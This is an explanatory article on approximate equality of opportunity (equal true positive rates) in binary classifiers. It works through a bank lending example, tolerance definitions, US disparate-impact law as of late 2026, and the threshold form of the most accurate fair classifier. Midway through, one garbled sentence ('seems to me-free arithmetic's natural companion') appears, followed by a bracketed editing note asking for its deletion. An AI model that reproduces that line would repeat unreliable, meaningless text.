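# Approximate equality of opportunity in binary classification

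## Binary classifiers and the requirement of equal true positive rates

Equality of opportunity is a fairness condition for binary classifiers, which are rules or trained models that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to give them a loan or admit them to a school. It requires a classifier to accept the same share of qualified people in every demographic group. An approximate version lets those shares differ by up to a stated amount. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave the condition its name in machine learning and the form that later papers use.

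The idea is much older. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers in educational and employment testing spent about a decade trying to define test fairness mathematically. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) trace the condition to 1973, when Nancy Cole defined fairness as equal true positive rates across subgroups. This research had largely stopped by the end of the 1970s without agreement on which definition to prefer, and Cole later called its results "ultimately disappointing".

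The term "equality of opportunity" comes from political philosophy, where it covers a family of doctrines. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, argue that most machine-learning definitions of fairness are inspired by that scholarship but not adequately grounded in it. In binary classification, the term means only equal true positive rates.

### From label to decision

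Consider a bank that decides on small loans. For each past borrower it has a set of features X, such as income and payment history, and a label Y, which is 1 if the person repaid and 0 if they defaulted. A new applicant has features but no label yet, so the bank has to guess. Its guess, written Ŷ, is the decision: 1 for a loan, 0 for a refusal. "Qualified" means only that Y = 1. An applicant who would repay is qualified however poor they look on paper, and at the time of the decision nobody knows for certain who these people are. (Some credit models code default as the positive outcome, which inverts the meaning of the error rates. *Classification*, a textbook chapter by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, lists this as a frequent source of confusion.)

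Most classifiers reach a decision in two steps. A model turns the features into a score, which in the simplest case is the probability that the label is positive, r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x). The bank then picks a threshold and accepts everyone whose score exceeds it. A threshold of one half maximizes accuracy, the share of decisions that match the label. Accepting a person with score r is correct with probability r and refusing them is correct with probability 1 − r, so accepting is more likely to be correct exactly when r is above one half. A lender who cares about profit will pick a different threshold. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt's interactive companion to the 2016 paper, uses a bank that earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default, which puts the break-even score at 0.70.

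The protected attribute, G, is the characteristic that defines the groups. For US lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 lists race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. The reach of the regulation that implements the Act is now in dispute. Two organizations sued in October 2026 after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau narrowed the regulation (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

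Leaving G out of the features does not prevent the decisions from depending on it. *Classification* gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female. One such feature is nearly useless for predicting sex, but a browsing history contains many, and a model can combine them to infer sex fairly accurately.

Groups can also differ in their base rate, the share of members whose label is positive. And a classifier can treat them differently in two ways that matter throughout this subject:

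- The true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), is the share of people who would repay whom the bank accepts.
- The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of people who would default whom the bank accepts.

The denominator of each rate is the number of people with that label, not the number the bank accepts. Of the people who would repay, the bank turns away a share equal to one minus the true positive rate.

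### A lending example

Suppose 2,000 people apply, 850 from group A and 1,150 from group B. Suppose also that the bank's score is exactly right, so three quarters of the people with a score of 0.75 would repay.

| Group | Score (repayment probability) | Applicants | Would repay | Would default | Decision at one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 600 | 450 | 150 | Accept |
| A | 0.20 | 250 | 50 | 200 | Refuse |
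| B | 0.75 | 400 | 300 | 100 | Accept |
| B | 0.40 | 250 | 100 | 150 | Refuse |
| B | 0.20 | 500 | 100 | 400 | Refuse |

Each group contains 500 people who would repay, so the base rate is 59% in group A and 43% in group B. The most accurate rule when no fairness condition applies, called the unconstrained optimum, accepts everyone whose probability of repaying is above one half. Under this rule, the bank accepts 750 people who would repay and refuses 750 who would default, so its decisions are correct for 1,500 of 2,000 applicants, an accuracy of 75%.

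In group A, the classifier accepts 450 of the 500 repayers, a true positive rate of 0.90. In group B, it accepts 300 of 500, a rate of 0.60. The gap, the absolute difference between the two rates, is 0.30. The false positive rate is also higher in group A, at 0.43 compared with 0.15 in group B.

The bank used one accurate score and one threshold for everybody. The gap arises because 90% of group A's repayers have a score of 0.75 and only 60% of group B's do. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls this infra-marginality. Error rates average over everyone in a group, including people far from the threshold, so they generally differ when the groups' risk distributions differ, and it is hard to tell from them whether anyone has discriminated. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) describes true positive rate parity as a common measure that can mislead when risk distributions differ,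 and points to an adjusted rate that Hegarty and colleagues proposed in 2025.

This is a good objection to treating the 0.30 as a measure of the bank's prejudice. It is weaker against the argument Hardt and colleagues gave, which is largely about who should bear the burden when a score is uninformative.

### The 2016 definition and its rationale

A binary predictor Ŷ satisfies equal opportunity, in the definition of Hardt and colleagues, if for groups a and b

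P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b).

In the loan case, people who would pay back a loan have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to. (The original uses the letter A for the protected attribute; G avoids a clash with group A.)

They began with two objections to demographic parity, which requires the same acceptance rate in every group, whatever the labels. First, a bank could satisfy it while choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Second, when base rates differ, it forbids even a perfect predictor. A bank with perfect foresight would lend only to the 1,000 repayers in the table, accepting 59% of group A and 43% of group B. That violates demographic parity, though it is hard to see whom the bank has wronged. The bank does satisfy equal opportunity, because a perfect predictor always has a true positive rate of 1 in both groups.

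An admissions example in Google's *Fairness* course material shows that an imperfect classifier can have equal true positive rates but unequal admission rates. A college considers 80 majority applicants, 35 of them qualified, and 20 minority applicants, 15 of them qualified. It admits 14 from the majority and 6 from the minority, all qualified. Qualified applicants in both groups have a 40% chance of admission, but the overall admission rate is 17.5% for the majority and 30% for the minority.

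Hardt and colleagues also claim that the criterion becomes easier to meet as the predictor becomes more accurate, so that fairness and accuracy improve together. This is true in the limit, but an individual improvement can narrow or widen the gap, depending on whose outcomes the model gets better at predicting. Suppose the bank buys data that reveal exactly which of group B's 250 applicants at 0.40 would repay. It lends to those 100 people, group B's true positive rate rises to 0.80, the gap shrinks to 0.10 and accuracy rises to 80%. If the bank instead bought the same kind of data about group A's 250 applicants at 0.20, accuracy would still rise, to 77.5%, but group A's true positive rate would rise to 1.00 and the gap would widen to 0.40.

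The argument from incentives seems to me-free arithmetic's natural companion.

[Correction: delete the one-line paragraph directly above, beginning "The argument from incentives seems"; it is a drafting slip. The section continues here.]

*Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning* (Hardt, 2016) also argues that requiring equal true positive rates shifts the burden of poor predictions from the individual to the decision maker, who then has an incentive to improve them. Take group B's 250 applicants at 0.40 again. A hundred of them would repay, but the bank cannot tell which. Under the one-half rule it refuses all 250, and the hundred who would repay can do nothing about it. If the bank has to raise group B's true positive rate to group A's level, it must lend to people it would otherwise refuse and absorb the extra defaults. Its poor predictions now cost it money, and it can collect better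 data to improve them. This incentive matters most for small groups, which a profit-maximizing lender may not otherwise find worthwhile to learn to classify well.

Equal opportunity relaxes equalized odds, a condition from the same paper that requires both the true and the false positive rates to be the same in every group. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, independently proposed equalizing both kinds of error, under the name "disparate mistreatment". Hardt and colleagues justify the weaker condition by noting that one outcome is often the advantaged one, such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion, and that no longer requiring equal false positive rates typically makes the classifier more useful, as it did in their credit-score case study.

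### What the condition leaves open

A classifier can satisfy the definition even if its true positive rates are low in both groups. A bank that refuses everyone has a true positive rate of zero in both groups, and an accuracy of 50% in the lending example. The incentive argument therefore has to assume that the bank closes the gap at least partly by accepting more of group B, and not only by refusing more of group A, which the definition does not require.

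Equal opportunity also allows false positive rates to differ, so the complaint about careless selection applies to it too. Suppose the bank keeps its rule for group A and accepts 90% of group B by lottery. The true positive rate is then 0.90 in both groups, but the false positive rate is 0.90 in group B and 0.43 in group A, and accuracy falls to 58%. Equalized odds would forbid this. Equal opportunity relies on the bank's own interest in accuracy or profit to prevent it, which is why the usual problem is to find the best classifier that meets the condition.

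Overall acceptance rates and repayment rates among accepted applicants may also differ between groups, which is why some other fairness criteria conflict with equal opportunity. To check the condition, a bank needs a clear preferred label and a record of each person's group, which it may not have.

### Two causal stories with the same numbers

Hardt and colleagues call their criterion oblivious because it depends only on the joint distribution of the prediction, the label and the group. With two groups and binary labels and decisions, eight probabilities determine whether a classifier satisfies it. An outsider can therefore use these probabilities to audit a secret credit score without seeing how it works. However, the criterion cannot distinguish between two quite different histories that produce the same eight probabilities, and Hardt and colleagues constructed such a pair.

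The label and the group each take the value +1 or −1, and half the population is in each group. In the first history, 88% of one group and 12% of the other repay. The bank sees a feature X₂, such as past financial activity, which equals the label plus random noise and is related to the group only through the label. It also sees X₁, such as the language an applicant speaks at home, which reveals the group. The most accurate score is R* = X₁ + X₂, which looks like profiling because it adds a bonus or penalty for group membership to the person's own record. Using X₂ alone would satisfy equalized odds.

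In the second history, the bank sees one feature X₃, such as income. Income differs between the groups, but repayment depends on income alone, with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2X₃)). The most accurate score is R* = X₃, which does not use group membership. This score violates equalized odds, although few people would call it directly discriminatory. Using X₃ − G instead corrects the violation by holding the richer group to a higher income standard.

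The distributions of the features can be chosen so that the label, the group, the most accurate score and the repaired score have exactly the same joint distribution in both histories. If the bank accepts everyone with a repayment probability above one half, the true positive rates are 0.98 and 0.50 in both. Any test that uses only these quantities must therefore give the same result for the profiling score and the income score. Observing the features hardly helps, because one dataset can contain all three with X₃ = X₁ + X₂, and the data do not show which of them is causal.

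*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) restates the difference in terms of causal paths. Its main example is admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments, although their rate within departments was slightly higher. An analyst who accepts department choice as a route for gender to affect admission calls it a "resolving" variable and objects only to influence that reaches the decision by other routes. The paper proves that no criterion computed from the joint distribution can, in general, determine whether such influence remains, even when the analyst has decided which variables are resolving.

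An analyst can sometimes tell the two histories apart by assuming faithfulness, a standard assumption in causal inference. The histories match only because some causal influences cancel exactly, and faithfulness rules out such cancellations. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that cancellations arise naturally when people design predictors, since the goal is often to remove a statistical dependence.

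Hardt and colleagues concluded that neither meeting nor breaking the condition proves whether a classifier is fair, but that a large gap is a reason to investigate. Philosophers disagree about how much any such statistic can show about fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Brian Hedden treats a different measure, calibration within groups, as necessary for fairness, while Deborah Hellman holds that unequal error ratios only suggest that something is wrong. In the lending example, the gap of 0.30 could come from lower incomes in group B or from thinner records on its members. The bank can remedy the thin records itself, but it cannot tell from the gap alone which explanation is true.

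## Ways of defining the tolerance

A classifier meets the approximate version of equality of opportunity, with tolerance δ, if the true positive rates of groups a and b differ by at most δ:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)| ≤ δ.

Setting δ to 0 gives the exact condition, and at δ = 1 every classifier passes. In the lending example, the unconstrained optimum has rates of 0.90 and 0.60, so the bank has to change its rule only if the tolerance is below 0.30. For equalized odds, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, call a predictor "α-discriminatory" if neither the gap in true positive rates nor the gap in false positive rates exceeds α. Without the requirement on false positive rates, their definition is the same as the condition above.

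Regulators and other authors measure the disparity differently, so a tolerance of 0.1 can be twice as strict under one definition as under another.

### Differences, ratios and rejections

If the bank keeps its rule for group A but also lends to group B's 250 applicants at 0.40, group B's true positive rate rises to 0.80 and the gap falls to 0.10.

The ratio form requires the lower rate divided by the higher one to be at least ρ. Here the ratio is 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89, so this classifier narrowly fails a ratio floor of 0.9, although it passes a difference limit of 0.10.

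If the higher rate is t, a minimum ratio of ρ allows a gap of up to (1 − ρ)t. Since t cannot exceed 1, a minimum ratio of 0.9 always keeps the gap to 0.10 or less. But limiting the gap to 0.10 does not guarantee a ratio of 0.9. Rates of 0.12 and 0.02 differ by 0.10, but their ratio is 0.17, and a qualified person in the first group is six times as likely to get a loan. A difference limit is therefore weak protection when a classifier accepts few qualified people, as one used by a very selective college might.

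When repayers' acceptance rates are high, the ratio of those rates can make a large disparity in rejections look small. With rates of 0.90 and 0.80, the bank refuses 50 of group A's 500 repayers and 100 of group B's 500. Group B's repayers are rejected twice as often, but the ratio is 0.89. With rates of 0.99 and 0.89, the ratio is slightly higher, at 0.90, yet group B's repayers are rejected eleven times as often. The difference between the groups is the same size whether one counts acceptances or rejections, because the two shares add up to one in each group.

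All of these forms are symmetric: they limit the disparity whichever group is behind. A one-sided bound names the group to protect and requires only that its rate not fall more than δ below the other's:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b) ≥ P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) − δ.

This definition suits an analyst worried about one group in particular. However, a bank that lends to everyone in group B and nobody in group A satisfies it, even at δ = 0.

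### More than two groups

With more than two groups, the definition must specify which groups to compare. *Fair Decision Rules for Binary Classification* (Günlük and Lawless, 2021) uses the largest gap between any two groups. This is always the highest rate minus the lowest, so with ten groups there is no need to calculate all 45 pairwise gaps.

Another approach requires each group's true positive rate to be within a bound β of the overall true positive rate, the share of all qualified applicants whom the classifier accepts. Two groups can meet this requirement and still be 2β apart, if one is β above the overall rate and the other β below. In the lending example, the bank accepts 850 of the 1,000 repayers, an overall rate of 0.85. Group A's rate is 0.05 higher and group B's is 0.05 lower, so the classifier meets a bound of 0.05 although the two groups' rates differ by 0.10.

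With two groups, the doubling depends on their sizes. The overall rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of the qualified applicants. If group A's share is w and the gap is d, group A's rate differs from the average by (1 − w)d and group B's by wd. In the example, w is one half, so each deviation is half the gap. If group A had 95% of the qualified applicants, group B's deviation would be 0.95d, and a bound of β would allow a gap of only about 1.05β. With three or more groups, the gap can be twice the bound even when one group is much larger than the rest, because the rates of two small groups can lie on opposite sides of the large group's rate.

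Ratios to the overall rate compound in a similar way. If every group's rate must be between 0.8 and 1.25 times the overall rate, the lowest can be as little as 0.64 times the highest.

The table gives each measure for the unconstrained optimum and for the rule that also accepts group B's applicants at 0.40.

| Measure | Rates of 0.90 and 0.60 | Rates of 0.90 and 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.30 | 0.10 |
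| Ratio, lower to higher | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Ratio of rejection rates among the qualified, B to A | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Largest deviation from the overall rate | 0.15 | 0.05 |

### A penalty in place of a limit

A designer can penalize the gap instead of capping it. Training then minimizes the error rate plus λ times the gap, where λ is a weight that the designer picks. Günlük and Lawless describe both options and choose the cap because it gives explicit control over how much unfairness to tolerate.

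A penalty does not let the designer set the gap directly, as the lending example shows. Accepting group B's applicants at 0.40 raises the error rate from 0.25 to 0.275 and cuts the gap from 0.30 to 0.10. This improves the penalized objective only if 0.20λ exceeds 0.025, which requires λ above 0.125. The gap therefore stays at 0.30 until λ passes 0.125, when it drops to 0.10. Once λ passes about 0.167, the best choice is to close the gap completely by also refusing some of group A. If a bank wanted a gap of 0.05, no value of λ would make that the only optimal gap. The jumps are this large because the example has only three distinct scores. They shrink with a finer score, but the designer still has to solve the problem to learn what gap a given λ produces.

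Papers also call a fairness condition "relaxed" when a training algorithm replaces it with a convex or linear stand-in that is easier to optimize, as many do. This is easy to confuse with a tolerance, but a classifier can satisfy the stand-in exactly and still have a large gap in true positive rates.

### Rates within the qualified of each group

Every form so far compares shares of the qualified people in each group. One could instead compare joint probabilities, such as the share of all applicants who are qualified, belong to group b and receive a refusal. Woodworth and colleagues warn against this because it could allow high refusal rates among the qualified members of small groups.

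Woodworth and colleagues consider a group whose qualified members, as a fraction of all applicants, equal a tenth of the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.10, they are 1% of applicants. Suppose a bank refuses all of them and accepts every qualified applicant from the other group. The joint probability of being qualified, in the group and refused is 0.01 for the small group and 0 for the other. The difference of 0.01 is well within the tolerance, although the true positive rates are 0 and 1. A tolerance on joint probabilities therefore lets the bank treat smaller groups worse. Using conditional rates removes this loophole. Woodworth and colleagues add that it also encourages organizations to collect enough data on minority groups, much as Hardt and colleagues argued for the exact condition.

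Dividing by the size of the whole group is not enough either. Even for the bank with perfect foresight, the share of applicants who are both qualified and accepted would differ between the groups by 0.15, because their base rates differ.

Conditional rates are unstable in small groups. If a group has 20 qualified members, one decision changes its rate by 0.05.

### Reasons for allowing a gap

Exact equality is often impossible on a finite sample. In an example from Woodworth and colleagues, one group has two qualified members and the other has three. If a classifier makes a definite decision about each person, the share of qualified members it accepts can only be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second. The two shares are therefore equal only if it accepts all five people or none. A tolerance of 0.17 would also allow it to accept one of the two and two of the three.

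Even when the groups' true positive rates match on a sample, they almost certainly differ in the population because of sampling error. Günlük and Lawless note that strictly meeting a fairness condition reduces accuracy in most non-trivial applications, which is another reason to allow some difference. A tight tolerance may also leave some people worse off, for instance when a bank closes the gap by refusing loans to more applicants from the better-treated group.

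These are reasons for some tolerance above zero, and they do not settle on a number.

### Defaults in software

Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, implements the overall-rate form of the criterion under the name "true positive rate parity". A user can set a difference bound or a ratio bound, with slack on the ratio that defaults to zero. If the user sets neither bound, the underlying class applies a difference bound of 0.01.

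A tolerance of 0.01 allows a gap of up to 0.02 between two groups, because each group is compared with the overall rate. In the lending example, that gap is 10 repayers out of 500. The tolerance is very tight for a group with 20 qualified members. The default is a programming convention, and users who accept it without considering it are choosing a fairly strict tolerance.

The library also accepts "control features", which divide the data into strata, and applies the constraint only within each stratum. An analyst who considers department choice a legitimate influence on admissions, as in the Berkeley case, could use this to compare men and women within each department.

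### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold is the "four-fifths rule" from US employment law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other federal bodies adopted it in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group that is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

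The agencies apply the figure loosely. A smaller difference can count against an employer if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger difference may be excused if it is based on small numbers, or if a recruitment drive has made the pool of applicants unusual. The guidelines also accept a procedure that has an adverse impact if the employer has validated it, for example by showing that it predicts job performance.

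A selection rate is the share of all applicants whom the employer accepts, qualified or not. The rule is therefore an approximate form of demographic parity, and it can disagree with equality of opportunity in both directions. The guidelines do not cover lending, but the bank's figures illustrate the point:

- The bank with perfect foresight falls short of four-fifths, with a ratio of 0.74, although it satisfies equality of opportunity exactly.
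- A bank that accepts group A's applicants at 0.75 and group B's at both 0.75 and 0.40 has selection rates of 71% and 57%. The ratio is just over 0.80, so it passes, with a gap in true positive rates of 0.10.
- Suppose the bank accepts the same number of people from group B but chooses perversely, taking all 250 at 0.40, 400 of the 500 at 0.20 and nobody at 0.75. The selection rates are unchanged and it still passes. Group B's true positive rate falls to 0.36, and the gap is 0.54.

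An organization that uses 0.8 as a floor for the ratio of true positive rates takes only the number from the guidelines, which contain no argument that 0.8 suits that purpose.

### The law in late 2026

The federal government is withdrawing support for the four-fifths rule and for the doctrine behind it, disparate-impact liability. Under this doctrine, an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages one group more than others, even without proof of intent to discriminate. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (May 2023) discussed how the doctrine may apply to hiring tools that use AI. Executive Order 14281 has since directed the commission to remove disparate-impact claims from its enforcement work, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

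The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion dated June 9, gives the fullest legal argument against the guidelines. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. The Office concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because liability for unequal outcomes alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid it. This objection applies to numerical tolerances in general, at least where the law enforces them, because an employer who knows the limit has a reason to adjust decisions to meet it.

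In place of the guidelines' approach, the Office would require a plaintiff to show that a specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause less. This standard sets no numerical limit, so a large disparity can be allowed if every way of reducing it makes selection less effective. If the standard applied to lending, the bank's extra loans to group B would not count as an equally effective alternative, because they lower accuracy from 75% to 72.5%. The Office's rejection of the view that only minorities can bring disparate-impact claims would also rule out a one-sided version of the test.

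The opinion does not bind the courts, and it described the guidelines as still in effect. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the commission planned a final rescission for November 2026, effective January 2027. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The law firm NT Lakis noted that the federal personnel office had already removed references to the guidelines from its regulations, effective July 31.

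Rescission would leave the statute in place. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it, according to the National Law Review. Employers would lose the federal method for validating a test but could still be sued over it. A growing number of states and cities are also adding requirements, including mandatory bias audits for automated hiring tools and their own disparate-impact standards. *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026) reported that experts were telling employers to keep analyzing adverse impact.

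Outside employment, the Justice Department has dropped disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal funds, and Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program thinks other agencies will probably follow.

Neither the guidelines nor the opinion criticizing them sets a tolerance on true positive rates. Such a rule would be hard to apply. An agency can calculate selection rates from a list of applicants and decisions, but to calculate true positive rates it would also need to know which rejected applicants would have done the job well, and employers seldom find that out.

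## The most accurate classifier at each tolerance

Many classifiers can meet a bank's chosen tolerance δ, including one that refuses every applicant, so the bank still has to choose among them. Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, asked what the most accurate of these classifiers looks like and how much less accurate it is than the unconstrained optimum. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, gave an explicit formula for it. The most accurate classifier uses one threshold per group. If the unconstrained optimum already meets the tolerance, both thresholds are one half. Otherwise, the group with the higher true positive rate gets a threshold above one half and the other group gets one below it.

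The derivation assumes that the bank knows each applicant's true probability of repaying, given their features and group. No real bank knows this, so the result is an upper bound on the accuracy a bank can achieve at each tolerance using the same features.

### Accuracy and the gap as sums over people

Let f be the probability that the classifier accepts a given person. For an ordinary classifier f is 0 or 1, and a value in between means the classifier decides by lottery. Let r be the person's score, and let a be 1 for group A and 0 for group B. Let p be the share of the whole population that is both in the person's group and qualified. In the lending example p is 500/2,000, or 0.25, for both groups.

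Start from the bank that refuses everyone. It is right about every defaulter, so its accuracy is the share of applicants who would default. Now let it accept one person with score r. The expected number of correct decisions changes by r − (1 − r), or 2r − 1. Adding this up over everyone gives

accuracy = P(Y = 0) + the population average of f × (2r − 1).

In the lending example, half the applicants would default, so rejecting everyone would be 50% accurate. The unconstrained optimum accepts half the applicants, all with a score of 0.75, which adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and brings the accuracy to 75%, as before.

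The gap works the same way. Accepting a person with score r adds r expected repayers to those the bank accepts from that group, and in a population of N people the group has Np repayers in all. The group's true positive rate therefore rises by r/(Np). Counting group A's acceptances as positive and group B's as negative,

gap = the population average of f × (2a − 1) × r/p,

because 2a − 1 is +1 for group A and −1 for group B.

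Both expressions are linear in f, which makes the problem easy. No term multiplies one person's decision by another's, so the effect of accepting an applicant does not depend on whom else the bank accepts. Linearity also means that a bank that tosses a coin to choose between two classifiers gets the average of their accuracies and the average of their gaps. Zeng and colleagues call any fairness measure that is linear in f a linear disparity measure, and they show that differences in acceptance rates and in false positive rates are also linear.

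### Buying a smaller gap

Suppose the bank starts from the unconstrained optimum and wants to shrink the gap while losing as little accuracy as possible. It can accept more people from group B or refuse more people from group A. Each change reduces accuracy by some amount per unit of gap removed.

Accepting someone from group B with a score r below one half costs (1 − 2r)/N in accuracy and removes r/(Np) of the gap, so the price is p(1/r − 2). By the same arithmetic, refusing someone from group A with a score above one half has a price of p(2 − 1/r). The lending example offers three ways to proceed:

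| Change | Price per unit of gap | Most it can change the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accept group B's applicants at 0.40 | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| Refuse group A's applicants at 0.75 | 0.167 | 0.90 |
| Accept group B's applicants at 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

Because the problem is linear, making one change does not affect how much accuracy another loses per unit of reduction in the gap. The bank should therefore start with the changes that lose the least accuracy per unit and stop when the gap is down to δ.

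Buying in order of price turns out to be the same thing as setting thresholds. Suppose the bank makes every change that costs less than some price t and none that costs more. In group B it accepts everyone for whom p(1/r − 2) is below t, which means everyone with r above p/(2p + t). In group A it keeps everyone for whom p(2 − 1/r) is above t, which means everyone with r above p/(2p − t). Zeng and colleagues write both in one line. Accept a person in group a when

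r > p / (2p − (2a − 1)t),

with t as close to zero as the tolerance allows. If group B were the one ahead, t would be negative and the two thresholds would move the other way.

At t = 0.125, the thresholds in the example are 0.67 for group A and exactly 0.40 for group B, so the bank becomes indifferent about group B's applicants at 0.40. At t = 0.167, the thresholds are 0.75 for group A and 0.375 for group B, and the bank becomes indifferent about group A's applicants at 0.75.

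### Why no other classifier does better

The formula follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, in which a tester wants to detect as many real effects as possible while keeping false alarms below a fixed rate. The bank's problem has the same form, since the bank maximizes one sum over people subject to a cap on another.

The proof is short. Give each person a net value, which is the accuracy gained by accepting them minus t times what accepting them adds to the gap:

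(2r − 1) − t × (2a − 1) × r/p.

The threshold rule accepts everyone whose net value is positive and refuses everyone whose net value is negative, so no other classifier can have a higher total. Suppose that t is positive and that the threshold rule has a gap of exactly δ. For any rival classifier that meets the tolerance,

accuracy of the threshold rule − tδ ≥ accuracy of the rival − t × (gap of the rival).

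The threshold rule is at least as accurate as any other classifier whose gap is at most δ. This includes classifiers that put group B ahead, because their gap is negative and therefore below δ.

If the unconstrained optimum already meets the tolerance, there is nothing to buy. Then t is zero and both thresholds are one half.

Zeng and colleagues also show that raising t from zero never improves accuracy and never widens the gap before the gap closes. A designer can therefore find every efficient compromise between accuracy and a small gap by varying t alone, without searching over classifiers.

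### What moves the thresholds

The share p appears in the formula because one person's outcome changes the rate more in a small group. Suppose qualified people from group A are 25% of the population and qualified people from group B are only 5%. At a price of 0.05, group A's threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.56, while group B's falls to 0.33. Accepting one more qualified person from group B raises B's rate five times as much as refusing one from group A lowers A's, so the bank adjusts group B's threshold more.

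Under equality of opportunity, the correction also depends on the person's score, because an acceptance counts in proportion to the person's chance of being qualified. Under demographic parity, every acceptance raises the group's acceptance rate equally. In their preprint *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) describe the demographic parity correction as additive and the equality of opportunity correction as multiplicative. Under equality of opportunity, accepting someone from group B with a score of 0.10 loses 16 times as much accuracy per unit of gap closed as accepting someone with a score of 0.40. Under demographic parity, it loses only four times as much.

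The most accurate classifier with no gap selects from group B strictly by score and has an accuracy of 70.8%. This partly answers the complaint that a bank could satisfy the condition by accepting 90% of group B by lottery. The bank could do that, but its accuracy would be 58%.

The bank may care about something other than accuracy, though. Zeng and colleagues extend the theorem to mistakes with unequal costs by replacing one half with the break-even score c. The threshold becomes cp/(p − (2a − 1)t), where t is now measured in units of the new objective. The rule keeps the same form, but the order of the losses can change completely.

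Suppose the bank earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default. Its break-even score is 0.70, so with no fairness condition it makes the same decisions as before and expects a profit of $50,000. Accepting a group B applicant at 0.40 now loses $300 on average, while refusing a group A applicant at 0.75 forgoes only $50. To close the gap at the highest profit, the bank therefore refuses 200 such applicants from group A, giving up $10,000, and lends to nobody new in group B. The incentive argument for equality of opportunity works only if banks don't respond this way. The bank still has some reason to improve its predictions, since better ones could recover part of the $10,000.

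### The trade-off curve

With accuracy as the objective again, the lending example gives the following results.

| Tolerance δ | Group A's true positive rate | Group B's true positive rate | Best accuracy | Price t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 75.0% | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 73.75% | 0.125 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 72.5% | 0.125 |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 71.67% | 0.167 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 70.83% | 0.167 |

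To reduce the gap from 0.30 to 0.10, the bank accepts group B's applicants at 0.40, losing 0.125 percentage points of accuracy for each percentage point of gap closed. Once it has accepted all 250 of them, the change that loses the least accuracy is to refuse some of group A's applicants at 0.75, and the loss rises to 0.167 points for each point of gap closed. Closing the gap entirely lowers accuracy by 4.17 percentage points, or about 83 more wrong decisions out of 2,000.

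The curve has a kink at a tolerance of exactly 0.10. Loosening the tolerance from there lowers the error rate by 0.125 per unit of tolerance, while tightening it raises the error rate by 0.167 per unit. Any t between these two values gives the same classifier. The table shows the smaller value, following the convention of Zeng and colleagues.

These two values of t are also the penalty weights λ at which the penalized optimum jumps, because t and λ are the same quantity. A designer using a cap chooses the gap and then finds t, while one using a penalty chooses λ and then finds the gap.

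Zeng and colleagues show that if a bank tightens its tolerance from δ₂ to δ₁, the accuracy it loses is at least t(δ₂) × (δ₂ − δ₁) and at most t(δ₁) × (δ₂ − δ₁). Going from 0.20 to 0.05 must therefore lower accuracy by between 1.88 and 2.5 percentage points, and the drop in the table is 2.08. Both bounds follow from the inequality in the proof above, applied once with each classifier as the rival.

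The lowest attainable error is a convex function of the tolerance, so each equal cut in the tolerance raises that error by at least as much as the one before. Choosing at random, with equal chances, between the best classifiers at tolerances of 0.20 and 0 gives a mixture with a gap of 0.10 and an accuracy of 72.29%, halfway between theirs. The best classifier at 0.10 must do at least as well, and it reaches 72.5%. The same argument works for any two points on the curve.

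Tightening the tolerance therefore reduces accuracy most when the tolerance is already close to zero. In the example, moving from exact equality to a tolerance of 0.05 recovers 0.83 points of accuracy, while moving from 0.25 to 0.30 recovers only 0.63. This is an argument for a small positive tolerance, although it doesn't account for how much the remaining gap of 0.05 matters to the people in group B.

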